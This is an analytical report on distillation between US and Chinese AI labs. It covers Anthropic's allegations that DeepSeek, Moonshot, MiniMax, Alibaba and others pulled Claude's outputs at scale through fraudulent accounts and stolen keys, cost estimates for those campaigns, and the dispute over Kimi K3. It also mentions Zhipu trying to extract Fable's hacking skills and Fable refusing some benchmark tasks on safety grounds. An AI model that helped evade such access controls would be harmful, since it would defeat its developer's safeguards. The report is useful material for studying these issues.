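In 2023 it was mostly Chinese developers who started from American models. Some took the weights of Meta's Llama, added Chinese words to its vocabulary and trained it further on Chinese text. Others used only Llama's architecture and trained their own weights. The Beijing start-up 01.AI did this for its Yi models, and acknowledged it after outside developers noticed. DeepSeek's first language model also largely followed Llama's architecture. Two of the six small models that DeepSeek later trained on R1's outputs started from Llama weights.

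OpenAI added another source in August 2025 with gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight reasoning models. OpenAI had hidden o1's raw reasoning, but gpt-oss's reasoning traces are fully visible, so anyone can study and copy them. Researchers at Alibaba Cloud used the larger gpt-oss model as the teacher for DASD-4B-Thinking, a reasoning model with 4 billion parameters. Because that model is small, it is little evidence of whether gpt-oss contributed to any of the leading Chinese models.

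By then the supply of strong open models was shifting to China. Epoch AI notes that several Chinese labs began publishing weights after R1, and that Baidu cited DeepSeek when it gave up its commitment to closed models. Meanwhile, Meta was reportedly moving towards closed releases.

The American company Cursor confirmed that its Composer 2 model was based on Kimi only after users spotted references to Kimi. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), Moonshot congratulated Cursor and said that Cursor had access to K2.5 through Fireworks AI under "an authorized commercial partnership". In an article for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, Wu (2026) writes that the American company Cognition and the British company Cosine also built software engineering products on Kimi models.

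Thinking Machines, the American lab founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, trained its first model, Inkling, from scratch on 45 trillion tokens. But the architecture mainly follows DeepSeek-V3, according to Wu, and Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that some of the training data came from open models, including Kimi K2.5. The lab used that data for the fine-tuning at the start of post-training, according to Raschka, and used most of the remaining compute for reinforcement learning.

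### Second-hand distillation

The use of K2.5 as a teacher is relevant to CNAS's argument that once one Chinese developer has distilled a US model's abilities, other Chinese developers can freely distill them from that developer's model. If CNAS is right, a US company would achieve very little by blocking every lab but one.

The mechanism is plausible. An open model is in some ways a better teacher than a closed one, because the student's developer can see complete reasoning traces and the full list of probabilities for each token, and nobody can close its account. On the other hand, each round of copying loses something. Suppose the original teacher scores $T$ on a test, every student starts at $b$, and each round closes a share $s$ of the gap between student and teacher. The first student reaches $b + s(T - b)$. A second student, taught by the first, reaches

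$$b + s^2(T - b).$$

The s1 model closed 70% of the gap with its teacher on the AIME, and the best Qwen model distilled from R1 closed 86%. At those rates, a model distilled from one of these students would close 49% or 74% of the gap with the original teacher. Filtering wrong answers out of the training data, or adding reinforcement learning, could make up the difference.

CNAS makes the claim in its introduction without naming a case. There is good evidence that labs distill from Chinese open models, since Thinking Machines did so with K2.5 and s1 did so with R1. It is still disputed whether those Chinese models had gained abilities from American ones. Anthropic accuses Moonshot of distilling Claude. If that is true and the outputs went into K2.5, Thinking Machines' model Inkling may have inherited something from Claude, and Thinking Machines, an American company, would be one of the clearest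 beneficiaries of second-hand distillation.

To measure how much distillation helps, CNAS suggests training the same Chinese base model twice, with and without the distilled data. It concedes that analysts can't get what they would need and that full-scale runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. A smaller, affordable experiment could test whether gpt-oss's capabilities pass second-hand through one model to another. Researchers could train one model on gpt-oss's outputs and an otherwise identical model without them, then use each to teach a new student model. Any difference between the two students would have come from gpt-oss at second hand.

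That experiment would show how much can survive two rounds of copying, but not what any Chinese lab has done. The best evidence of that would be a lab's own records of which teacher models it used. Without those records, investigators could look for a peculiar error of a US model that appeared first in, say, one of Moonshot's Kimi models, and then in another lab's model only after Moonshot had published the Kimi model's weights. The case would be stronger if the later model also had quirks that Kimi had and the US model lacked, because the second lab could not have picked those up from the US model. A general resemblance to Claude would prove little, because both labs might have queried Claude themselves or trained on web pages containing its answers.

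### Who gains from open weights

A lab whose own model is better than the best open one has little use for that model's weights, but it can still use the methods published with them. Labs with more compute may gain more from these methods. Epoch AI points out that some innovations, such as the Transformer architecture used in today's language models, save proportionally more compute at larger scales.

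Companies that build on open models sometimes publish what they learn. Cursor, for example, reports that it trained Composer 2 with DeepSeek's GRPO algorithm but left out the step that divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. Other researchers had proposed this change in 2025, and Cursor's report explains the problem it avoids. If all four answers to a problem are correct, but two earn 0.99 instead of 1 because they are slightly too long, the standard deviation is only 0.005. Dividing by it gives advantages of +1 and −1, the same as if two answers had been right and two wrong. Without the division, the advantages are +0.005 and −0.005, so trivial differences no longer dominate the training. Moonshot and OpenAI can both learn from Cursor's experience. However, Cursor has not released Composer's weights, so Moonshot gave away more technology than it got back.

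Publishing K3's weights also helped Moonshot by letting other companies serve the model on their own chips, which is especially valuable to a lab that can't buy enough of them. Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers three days after it unveiled K3 because it had run short of computing capacity, according to *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026). Moonshot can also charge companies that serve the model. K3's licence, as quoted by Willison, requires companies that sell access to models and have revenue above $20 million over 12 months to reach a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially.

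Open weights help any lab whose models are less capable than the best open model. In 2023 that included most Chinese labs, and Llama gave them a head start. By 2026 the main beneficiaries were smaller Chinese labs and American companies such as Harvey. Open weights can therefore help explain why several Chinese developers are close to one another, but they explain much less about why the best Chinese models are close to those of OpenAI and Anthropic, whose strongest models are closed. At the frontier, the exchange favours the follower only if Chinese labs first extract something useful from the closed models.

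## The campaigns Anthropic reported against Claude

Anthropic has made the most detailed public claims that Chinese labs extract something useful from closed models. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published on 23 February 2026, describes campaigns by DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. Anthropic says the three labs had more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, each consisting of one request and the model's response. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, and the labs allegedly gained access through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

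| Lab | Exchanges | What the lab allegedly wanted | Grounds for naming the lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning on many kinds of task, grading of answers, rewrites of politically sensitive questions | Coordinated accounts with shared payment methods, and request metadata that led to particular researchers |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | Agents' reasoning and tool use, coding, data analysis, computer use, vision | Metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
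| MiniMax | over 13 million | Agents' coding and use of tools | Metadata, infrastructure, and timing that fitted the company's public product plans |

Most of the activity involved agentic work. Lambert wrote in Interconnects that no other model quite matched Claude Opus 4.6 at such work, so Claude was an obvious choice of teacher model.

DeepSeek's requests were fewer and more varied. Some gave Claude a finished answer and asked it to imagine the reasoning behind it and write it out step by step. The result may not match the reasoning Claude actually used, but it is still a worked solution for a student model to imitate. DeepSeek also had Claude write harmless alternatives to questions about dissidents and party leaders. Anthropic thinks DeepSeek probably did this to teach its own models to avoid such subjects, which would make them safer to release in China but no more capable.

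Anthropic detected the MiniMax campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours. If Anthropic is right that MiniMax was collecting training data, MiniMax could start collecting it from a new Claude model almost immediately, so its lag behind that model would come from training, not from waiting for access. But engineers who use Claude for their ordinary work also switch to a new model as soon as it appears, so the switch alone doesn't prove that MiniMax was collecting training data.

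Anthropic's account is better evidence than anything OpenAI has published about DeepSeek, because it gives counts, purposes and an approximate example of the prompts. The example asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and show its complete reasoning. Anyone might send such a prompt once, but Anthropic says variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

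Outsiders still can't check the attribution because Anthropic hasn't released the underlying records. Anthropic says it has "high confidence" in the attribution and that other companies saw the same activity in some cases. It does release such details about other kinds of misuse. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), its September report, lists domains and a network address for a group of fake dating apps, but nothing similar for the distillation campaigns.

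*Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes no reply from the three labs. It reports that Anthropic had not announced a lawsuit and that much of the online reaction was unsympathetic. Five months earlier, Anthropic had paid $1.5 billion to settle a case over books it had allegedly downloaded from pirate libraries to train its models. That history may make Anthropic an unconvincing defender of intellectual property, but it has no bearing on whether its allegations against the labs are true.

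### What the outputs would have cost

The number of exchanges is hard to interpret without knowing how long they were. Lambert assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange for MiniMax and Moonshot. At that length, MiniMax's 13 million exchanges would total 130 to 325 billion tokens.

For Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, its strongest models that winter, Anthropic's list price was \$5 per million input tokens (what the customer sends) and \$25 per million output tokens (what Claude writes). Pricing every token as output gives a ceiling on MiniMax's bill:

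$$130{,}000 \times \$25 = \$3.25 \text{ million} \qquad\qquad 325{,}000 \times \$25 \approx \$8.1 \text{ million}$$

The table applies the same calculation to all three labs.

| Lab | Tokens | Most it would have cost at list price |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 1.5 to 3.75 billion | \$37,500 to \$94,000 |
| Moonshot | 34 to 85 billion | \$850,000 to \$2.1 million |
| MiniMax | 130 to 325 billion | \$3.3 million to \$8.1 million |

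The bill could have been higher only if a lab used older models, such as Opus 4.1, which cost \$75 per million output tokens. It was probably much lower, because an agent usually resends the whole conversation with each request, so most of the tokens in a long exchange are input. If nine-tenths were input, the average price would fall to \$7 per million tokens and MiniMax's bill to between \$0.9 million and \$2.3 million. Some accounts may have cost the labs even less, because Anthropic says the resellers behind them often used stolen credit cards and API keys.

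The same adjustment reduces the amount of useful training text. By the first calculation, MiniMax collected 6 to 16 times as many tokens as the 20 billion in Olmo 3's fine-tuning set. If Claude wrote only a tenth of them, that leaves 13 to 33 billion, about the size of Olmo 3's set. That is still several times the 4.3 billion tokens that DeepSeek used to train its small models on R1's outputs.

DeepSeek collected much less. Lambert's assumption probably overestimates its total, since grading an answer or rewriting a question takes less text than a long coding task. If the exchanges were as long as the average example in R1's fine-tuning data, DeepSeek collected about 0.8 billion tokens, worth \$20,000 at most.

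These are small sums for the companies involved. MiniMax spent an estimated \$141 million on compute for research and development in the year to September 2025, so even the highest figure for its Claude outputs is under 6% of that. DeepSeek hasn't published a comparable budget, but the highest figure for its Claude outputs is about a third of the \$294,000 it reports for turning V3 into R1.

Anthropic's February report argued that distillation strengthens the case for export controls because extraction at scale "requires access to advanced chips". But fine-tuning on text takes few chips by the standards of a large lab. Moonshot pre-trained Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens, so training once on the estimated 34 to 85 billion tokens of Claude's outputs would add about 0.2% to 0.5% to the pre-training compute. Anthropic's argument is stronger for reinforcement learning, which uses far more compute.

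### Alibaba and the later figures

On 10 June 2026 Anthropic made a larger accusation in a letter to Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren, the senior Republican and Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee. It accused operators affiliated with Alibaba and its Qwen lab of conducting more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude between 22 April and 5 June, allegedly through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne (*Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*, 2026). In the letter, Anthropic called this "the largest known distillation attack on Anthropic to date" (quoted in Quartz, 2026).

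Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters. It also gave no reply to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, according to Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*. They instead quote Tian Feng, who used to run a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime. Tian said distillation was a common way to compress models, and called the accusation an attempt to "kick away the ladder". (Anthropic later accused SenseTime as well.)

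The September report raised the numbers again and named seven labs, giving counts for five. The last two columns of the table are calculated from those counts, using Lambert's assumption to estimate tokens.

| Lab | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | 1.6 million | 1.5 to 3.8 trillion |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million | 250,000 | 230 to 575 billion |
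| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | 860,000 | 121 to 303 billion |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | 200,000 | 34 to 85 billion |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | 20,000 | 4 to 10 billion |

The two Alibaba figures overlap in time, so they can't be added together. The letter's figure works out at 640,000 exchanges a day. For the total from May to July to reach 151 million, either Alibaba must have averaged at least 2.2 million a day after 5 June, or Anthropic must have found more of Alibaba's earlier traffic. Anthropic doesn't explain the difference.

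Some of these exchanges can't simply have been training data. At Lambert's rate, Alibaba collected between a tenth and a quarter as much text as DeepSeek used to pre-train V3, which is far more than a lab would normally use for fine-tuning. The exchanges may have been much shorter than he assumed. Anthropic also says that Alibaba used Claude as an engineering assistant, to build its training infrastructure and help with research on model architecture, which benefits a rival but isn't distillation.

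The counts for Moonshot and DeepSeek also include requests from the companies' own customers. Anthropic alleges that both companies secretly passed these requests to Claude, so people who thought they were using Kimi or a DeepSeek model got Claude's answers. Moonshot allegedly forwarded almost 300,000 requests over ten days and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. The forwarded requests included confidential material, such as live credentials for a Russian government database that reached Anthropic through DeepSeek.

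Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026) led with Anthropic's allegation that Chinese AI models had leaked Chinese users' data. If true, this is embarrassing for reasons that have little to do with distillation. Caixin set the charges beside a statement from China's Ministry of Commerce, which had called similar US government accusations baseless in fact and law. According to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, the ministry had also rejected an accusation about Kimi K3 and argued that distillation is common in both countries.

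### How much the outputs helped

Anthropic claims in its February report that the rapid progress of these labs depends "in significant part on capabilities extracted from American models". The report describes what the labs asked for and how often, but it does not measure how good their models would have been without those capabilities.

In September Anthropic added that, in its own research, distillation produced significant gains in agentic work, coding and reasoning with fewer exchanges than the labs had collected, though it published no figures. The claim is believable, since 1,000 examples were enough to greatly improve the s1 model's reasoning. But s1 began as an ordinary chat model with no training in long reasoning, whereas DeepSeek and Moonshot had been training their own reasoning models for more than a year, so they had less to gain from each example.

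Anthropic also says that Alibaba distilled Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 into Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. Alibaba released the first Qwen 3.5 models in February 2026, two months before the earliest of the 151 million exchanges that Anthropic has counted, so those exchanges could not have contributed to the first models' performance. Either Anthropic has evidence of an earlier campaign, or it means later versions of Qwen 3.5.

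Lambert thought the 150,000 exchanges attributed to DeepSeek in the February figures would have a negligible effect on its next model and were probably the work of a small team that much of the company didn't know about. He thought it extremely unlikely that DeepSeek had used Claude's grades during live reinforcement learning, because the requests were spread over so many accounts. He judged that MiniMax and Moonshot had collected enough to meaningfully improve their models' later training. But he didn't consider distillation a crucial factor in the labs' abilities, and doubted that anyone could easily convert its effect into months of catching up.

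Lambert reasoned that the value of a teacher model varies a great deal with the skill being taught. A lab with no training pipeline for a task can make very large gains by quickly collecting examples from the best model. Once several models are good at the task, it matters much less which one the lab copies. He expected Claude's advantage as a teacher of agents to fade within months, as had already happened with mathematics.

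The September figures undercut one of these judgements. If DeepSeek made 12.1 million exchanges with Claude in two weeks of July, that is 80 times the number Lambert dismissed as negligible. Many may have been ordinary customer requests, but DeepSeek's use of Claude can no longer safely be called negligible. Lambert could still be right about the model he had in mind.

Lambert also objected that in reinforcement learning, a teacher model can't make the student model's attempts for it. The later allegations don't refute this, but they suggest that the labs used Claude for other parts of the process. According to Anthropic, Zhipu had Claude write tasks, solutions and tests. Anthropic also says that Xiaomi had Claude reconstruct programmers' working environments from records of past conversations, and that Alibaba used it to develop the environments in which its models make their attempts. One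 good environment can be reused for thousands of attempts, so this help could matter far more than the number of exchanges suggests.

A US official told Reuters in November that Washington believes industrial-scale distillation is the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with US models, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). But two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations said it was only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design, and neither side offered a measurement of its effect.

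Trends in capability don't settle how much extraction has helped Chinese labs either. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, by SCSP, a Washington think tank that wants stronger protection for US models, warns that convergence doesn't establish causation and that Anthropic's counts are unverified. By SCSP's rough reading of Epoch AI's capability index, the Chinese frontier was 3 points behind the US frontier in January 2025 and 9 points behind that November, so the gap was growing for most of the year before Anthropic's first report. This counts against the view that extraction drives the whole trend, although the gap might have grown faster without it.

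ByteDance may have refused to distill, which would make it a useful comparison with the accused labs. According to *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful* (Stan, 2026), its founder, Zhang Yiming, reportedly barred researchers from distilling rivals' models and accepted slower progress as a result. If ByteDance's models had fallen well behind those of the accused labs, that would support Anthropic's account. But ByteDance is also one of China's largest buyers of AI chips, so its compute could have made up for what it lost by not distilling. The comparison would be informative only between labs with similar resources.

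On the whole, Lambert's view fits the evidence better than Anthropic's. The labs are unlikely to have gone to so much trouble for outputs that didn't help, and a good teacher model should be valuable for the agentic skills they allegedly targeted. Progress on those skills may turn out to depend "in significant part" on distillation, but Anthropic hasn't shown that the labs' progress in general does.

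### Copying in the open

Much of the Chinese use of American models' outputs isn't secret. In November 2026 Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. According to AsiaOne, they show that distillation is spreading from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use, and that companies are building software to automate it and hiring specialists to prepare the data.

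One of the earliest examples is a study from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, published in November 2024. The researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with the cheaper GPT-4o mini, and assembled 10,750 training examples in two languages to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. The study came two months after OpenAI announced o1 and two months before DeepSeek released R1. Chinese academics were training models on o1's answers, and writing about it, well before OpenAI accused DeepSeek of extracting the reasoning of OpenAI's models.

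Alibaba's researchers have also been open about the practice. In an April 2025 paper, they described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese, then refining and scoring it before training small Qwen models on it. In February 2026, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the food-delivery company Meituan used GPT-4o to plan how several AI agents should divide up programming problems, and trained a smaller model to do the same. Alibaba, Meituan and the university did not respond to Reuters.

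These projects differ from the alleged campaigns in scale as well as openness. MiniMax's 13 million exchanges are about 1,200 times the number of examples in the o1 study. The published work also tends to use older or cheaper teachers. GPT-4o was nearly two years old when the Meituan paper came out, whereas MiniMax allegedly switched to a new Claude model within a day of its release. Last year's teacher is adequate for a team that wants a small model for one job, but not for a lab trying to match the frontier.

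Researchers who train a Qwen model on GPT-4o's answers and publish a paper about it may break OpenAI's terms just as a covert campaign does, but AI companies have tolerated small projects. Lambert recalls in Interconnects that American academics and open-model developers worried a lot about these terms in 2022 and 2023, and stopped worrying in 2024 because no company had acted against the smaller groups.

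The Chinese government encourages distillation in general. In January 2026 eight agencies published a plan for AI in manufacturing that supports it as a way to make models cheaper to run, but the documents Reuters reviewed contain no instruction to distill American models. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation is attractive because it saves computing power. A team can pay for an American model to solve a hard problem once, then train on the answer as often as it likes. The Shanghai researchers warned that relying too heavily on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers dependent on breakthroughs by the companies whose models they were copying.

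## Kimi K3 and the charge that it copied Claude Fable 5

On 16 July 2026 Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, an open-weight model that came close to the best American models on many tests. Six days later the White House accused the company of distilling Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's most powerful publicly available model, to make K3. Both models have public release dates, so outsiders can at least check whether the timing is plausible.

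| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public |
| 12 June | Anthropic switches Fable 5 off for all customers after a US export-control order |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores Fable 5 worldwide |
| 16 July | Moonshot unveils K3 |
| 22 July | Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accuses Moonshot |
| 26 July | Moonshot publishes K3's weights |

### The accusation and the first replies

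Kratsios made the accusation in a post on X. According to Chow's *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (2026), Kratsios presented no evidence that Fable's outputs had gone into K3, and AI researchers disagreed about whether the timing made that possible. Semafor's *US says China's Moonshot stole from Anthropic* (2026) reports that the administration also accused Moonshot of obtaining restricted Nvidia chips abroad and threatened sanctions.

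Shen (2026) reports in *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* that several AI experts called the accusation "political" or "reckless". Some pointed out that nobody holds copyright in a model's output. That matters for whether distillation is theft, but not for whether it happened.

Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, replied with a joke on X: "We trained a brand new frontier model in JUST 15 DAYS." Xian was counting from Fable's return on 1 July. The joke is a good argument against the claim that Moonshot built K3 from scratch out of Fable's outputs. It doesn't address the more modest possibility that Moonshot used Fable to improve a nearly finished model, and it isn't a company statement denying that.

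### What Moonshot built

K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses 104 billion of them for each token, compared with 1.04 trillion and 32.6 billion for Kimi K2. It can take in a million tokens at once. Moonshot AI says in its launch announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), that changes to the architecture, training and data made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient as K2 at turning compute into capability.

After pre-training and supervised fine-tuning, Moonshot used reinforcement learning to train nine specialised versions of the model, one for each combination of three fields (general, agentic and coding) and three levels of thinking effort. It then merged the nine into one, according to a summary of the technical report, *Kimi K3*.

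The table gives a selection of scores from the model card, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*.

| Test | Kimi K3 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE (software engineering) | 67.5 | 70.0 | 73.0 | 59.0 |
| FrontierSWE (software engineering) | 81.2 | 86.6 | 71.3 | 66.7 |
| SWE-Marathon (long coding tasks) | 42.0 | 35.0 | 39.0 | 40.0 |
| BrowseComp (finding facts online) | 91.2 | 88.0 | 90.4 | 84.3 |
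| OSWorld 2.0 (operating a computer) | 58.3 | 66.1 | 62.6 | 55.7 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 93.5 | 92.6 | 94.1 | 91.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, without tools | 43.5 | 53.3 | 44.5 | 49.8 |

The model card has scores for both K3 and Fable on 33 tests of reasoning, coding and agentic work, and K3 leads on 13 of them. A few of those leads are doubtful because the weaker Opus 4.8 can answer when Fable refuses a request on safety grounds, as it did on 35% of the SWE-Marathon tasks.

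Moonshot says K3 trails Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall, with a "noticeable gap" in user experience. K3 also scored below Fable, 57.1 to 59.9, on an index compiled by an outside testing company, Artificial Analysis, according to CodePointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*. The next best open-weight model, Zhipu's GLM-5.2, scored 51.1.

### Eighteen days of access

Fable was released 37 days before K3's launch, but nobody could use it for about half of that time. On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, including its own non-citizen staff, and the company had no reliable way to check who was one, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026). Anthropic therefore disabled the model for everyone, as Greenberg Traurig explains in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends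 Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026). That left three days of access in June and 15 in July within the window that the government's later charge depends on.

Moonshot also needed part of July for testing. According to the Moonshot AI model card, the company ran SWE-Marathon on a version of the tasks dated 9 July, so at least some testing took place in the last week before the launch. Any training on Fable's outputs had to come before this testing or overlap with it.

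Earlier access would change the calculation. Anthropic says it has seen no distillation attempts against Mythos 5, Fable's more tightly controlled sibling, or Mythos Preview, an earlier model of this kind. A pre-release tester could have passed on Fable's outputs, but nobody has published evidence of that.

### What Fable could have added at each stage

Pre-training is the easiest stage to rule out. If Moonshot trained K3 on as many tokens as *Kimi K2* reports for K2, 15.5 trillion, the usual six-operations rule gives

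$$6 \times (1.04 \times 10^{11}) \times (1.55 \times 10^{13}) \approx 9.7 \times 10^{24}$$

operations, about three times as many as K2 needed. The cluster of 2,048 chips on which DeepSeek trained V3 would take about 160 days to do this. A company with several times as many chips, or with newer ones, could do it within 37 days, but would have no time left for anything else. Epoch AI assumes in its estimates of R&D spending that companies use the compute for a model several months before they release it.

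Much of K3's design was older still. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) compares K3's published configuration with that of Kimi Linear, an earlier Moonshot model with 48 billion parameters. Both models arrange their attention layers in the same pattern, although K3 is 58 times as large. So Moonshot had settled on the outline of K3, and very probably trained the base model, before Fable existed as a product.

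Fable could most easily have helped with supervised fine-tuning. Anthropic's September count for Moonshot averages about 250,000 exchanges a day across all Claude models. If all of them had gone to Fable for 18 days, Moonshot would have had 4.5 million exchanges. If these were as long as Lambert assumes, and Fable wrote a tenth of the tokens, they would contain between 4.5 and 11 billion tokens of Fable's text, at least as much as DeepSeek used to train its small models on R1's outputs. Training K3 on this text once would take one to three hours on a cluster that ran as fast as DeepSeek's did for V3. These figures are a ceiling, because most of the traffic Anthropic describes went to other Claude models. But 18 days was long enough to collect and use a substantial set of examples.

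Reinforcement learning comes after fine-tuning, so a lab that adds new fine-tuning examples in July has to either repeat the reinforcement learning or add the examples to an otherwise finished model. Repeating all of it would have been a huge job. Moonshot created 51.2 million sandboxes, small virtual computers in which the model practises its tasks, across training and testing, according to GenAI Assembling's *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*. Starting that many in 18 days would mean starting about 33 every second.

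A shorter training run at the end is more realistic. LMSYS (2026), a group that develops software for running language models, trained a small add-on for K3 with 12 hours of reinforcement learning and raised its score on the 2024 AIME from 43.3% to 76.7%. The starting score is oddly low for a model that gets 93.5% on GPQA Diamond, so the setup may have limited how long K3 could think. If so, the run mostly trained K3 to work within that limit. Still, it shows that late tuning can change a model's measured performance within a day.

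Fable could also have graded K3's answers or written practice problems during reinforcement learning. It could not have been one of the teachers in the final merging stage, which uses a stricter kind of distillation. There, K3 writes an answer itself, and the specialised version for that kind of task serves as the teacher. In the usual form of this method, the reward for each token $y_t$ is

$$r_t = \log \frac{p_{\text{teacher}}(y_t)}{p_{\text{student}}(y_t)}.$$

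If the student assigns a token a 10% probability and the teacher assigns it 40%, the reward is about +1.39. If the teacher assigns it only 2.5%, the reward is about −1.39. Moonshot limits the size of the reward so that single tokens don't dominate. The calculation requires the teacher's probability for every token K3 writes, which Claude's API doesn't provide.

Lambert objected that the timelines don't match. Before Kratsios's post, he had written in Interconnects' *Kimi K3* that if distillation from closed US models contributed to K3, it was "at most to a relatively small degree". He is right that the timing rules out copying from Fable during nearly all the expensive work on K3. There was still time for a late round of fine-tuning on Fable's outputs, which might have improved K3's coding style or its handling of particular tools, but it is hard to see how that could have lifted a mediocre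 model to within three points of Fable on a broad index.

### Other explanations for K3's quality

Scale explains much of K3's improvement over K2. K3 probably used about three times as much pre-training compute and, if Moonshot's figure is right, used it 2.5 times as efficiently. Together, these gains are equivalent to training K2 with about eight times the compute, which should produce a much better model even without distillation.

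However, the efficiency figure is Moonshot's own, and part of the gain comes from better "data recipes", which could include synthetic text from a stronger model. Moonshot's announcement doesn't say how much of the gain comes from data and how much from architecture.

K3's architectural changes are public, and other developers can test them. In an ordinary attention layer, the model keeps a record of every earlier token, so its memory use grows with the length of the text. Kimi Delta Attention, which K3 uses in 69 of its 93 layers, replaces that record with a fixed-size table of 128 by 128 numbers for each attention head. Because this table loses detail, the other 24 layers use a version of the multi-head latent attention that K2 took from DeepSeek. Ravid Shwartz-Ziv, an AI researcher at New York University, singled out this hybrid design in a post quoted in MarketWatch's *Meet Kimi K3, the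 newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley*. The memory savings matter most for long agentic tasks, which K3 does well.

Moonshot also found a better way to divide work among K3's 896 experts. If the router sends too many tokens to a few experts, the chips holding the others sit idle. DeepSeek-V3 corrected this by raising or lowering each expert's score in fixed steps. Moonshot calculates the correction directly from the distribution of scores, which reacts faster when the load changes. This is also fast following, but Moonshot started from a published Chinese method and improved it.

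Interconnects adds some explanations that are harder to test. One is that Chinese labs have served fewer customers, so more of their compute can go to training. Lambert also gives some credit to the lower cost of catching up. With R1, he says, DeepSeek had been very quick to adopt a new idea, whereas with K3 Moonshot was scaling up data, algorithms and tools that everybody already knew about.

Anastasios Angelopoulos, who runs the model-ranking company Arena, told The Information that K3 challenges the perception that Chinese open models advance simply by learning from American ones. Florian Brand of the AI company Prime Intellect told MarketWatch that worries about distillation are largely overblown because it takes up only a small part of training. Brand may be right that the worries are overblown, but the reason is a poor one, because a short stage of training can have a large effect,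 as the s1 model's 26 minutes of fine-tuning did.

The other half of Kratsios's accusation, which concerns servers with Nvidia's advanced GB300 Blackwell chips, including some allegedly in Thailand, offers one more explanation. The Information's *Chinese AI Startup Moonshot Seeks More Nvidia Blackwell Chips for Next Model* (2026) reports that Moonshot trained K3 on Nvidia chips and would need more of the advanced ones for its planned successor, K4. US rules are supposed to keep those advanced chips from Chinese firms. Moonshot's model card mentions the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for China, but only as hardware for some of the tests.

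Both accusations could be true. But the larger Moonshot's supply of restricted chips was, the less of K3's performance has to be explained by copying Fable. If Moonshot trained K3 on a large Blackwell cluster, K3 is also a weaker example of a lab matching the frontier with little compute.

### The claims of September 2026

The NSA, CISA and FBI endorsed the charge in their September advisory, saying that Moonshot "extracted significant Claude Fable 5 data to train its Kimi-K3 model" and that it used GPT-4o data to train K2. They didn't say how much Fable data Moonshot obtained, when, or at which stage of training it used the data.

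The agencies list 18 model names from which Moonshot allegedly distilled skills such as software engineering and mathematics. Like the list for DeepSeek, this one is odd. One entry is gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI published for anyone to use. Two others, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Image and Nano Banana, are the same Google model. Apart from Fable, every model listed dates from 2025 or earlier, so the list includes none of the Claude Opus models that Anthropic released in the first half of 2026, when Moonshot was presumably preparing K3's training data.

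Anthropic's own account, published on 10 September according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026), is almost the opposite. Anthropic says only one case in its report involved Fable or a Mythos-class model. In that case Zhipu, a different company, tried to learn Fable's hacking skills but gave up because of Fable's safeguards. Anthropic says the traffic in Moonshot's case went mostly to Opus.

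The agencies may still be right, since Anthropic presents only a selection of cases and the government may have sources that Anthropic lacks. But the agencies' claim needs more support than it has. Anthropic has the records of who used Fable and a strong commercial reason to report that Moonshot copied it, and it did not do so in its most detailed publication on the subject.

Moonshot or somebody working for it did use Fable in some way before 16 July, because its launch announcement includes Fable's results on Moonshot's private coding benchmark. For one set of tests, Moonshot says that a third party ran Fable. Records of such tests would show Fable answering Moonshot's tasks, and an investigator could mistake them for the collection of training data. (They could also become training data afterwards.)

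The more serious allegation in Anthropic's report is that Moonshot secretly used Claude to answer some Kimi users. Anthropic says Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests over ten days through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. It also says Moonshot used saved exchanges to extract Claude's reasoning for training.

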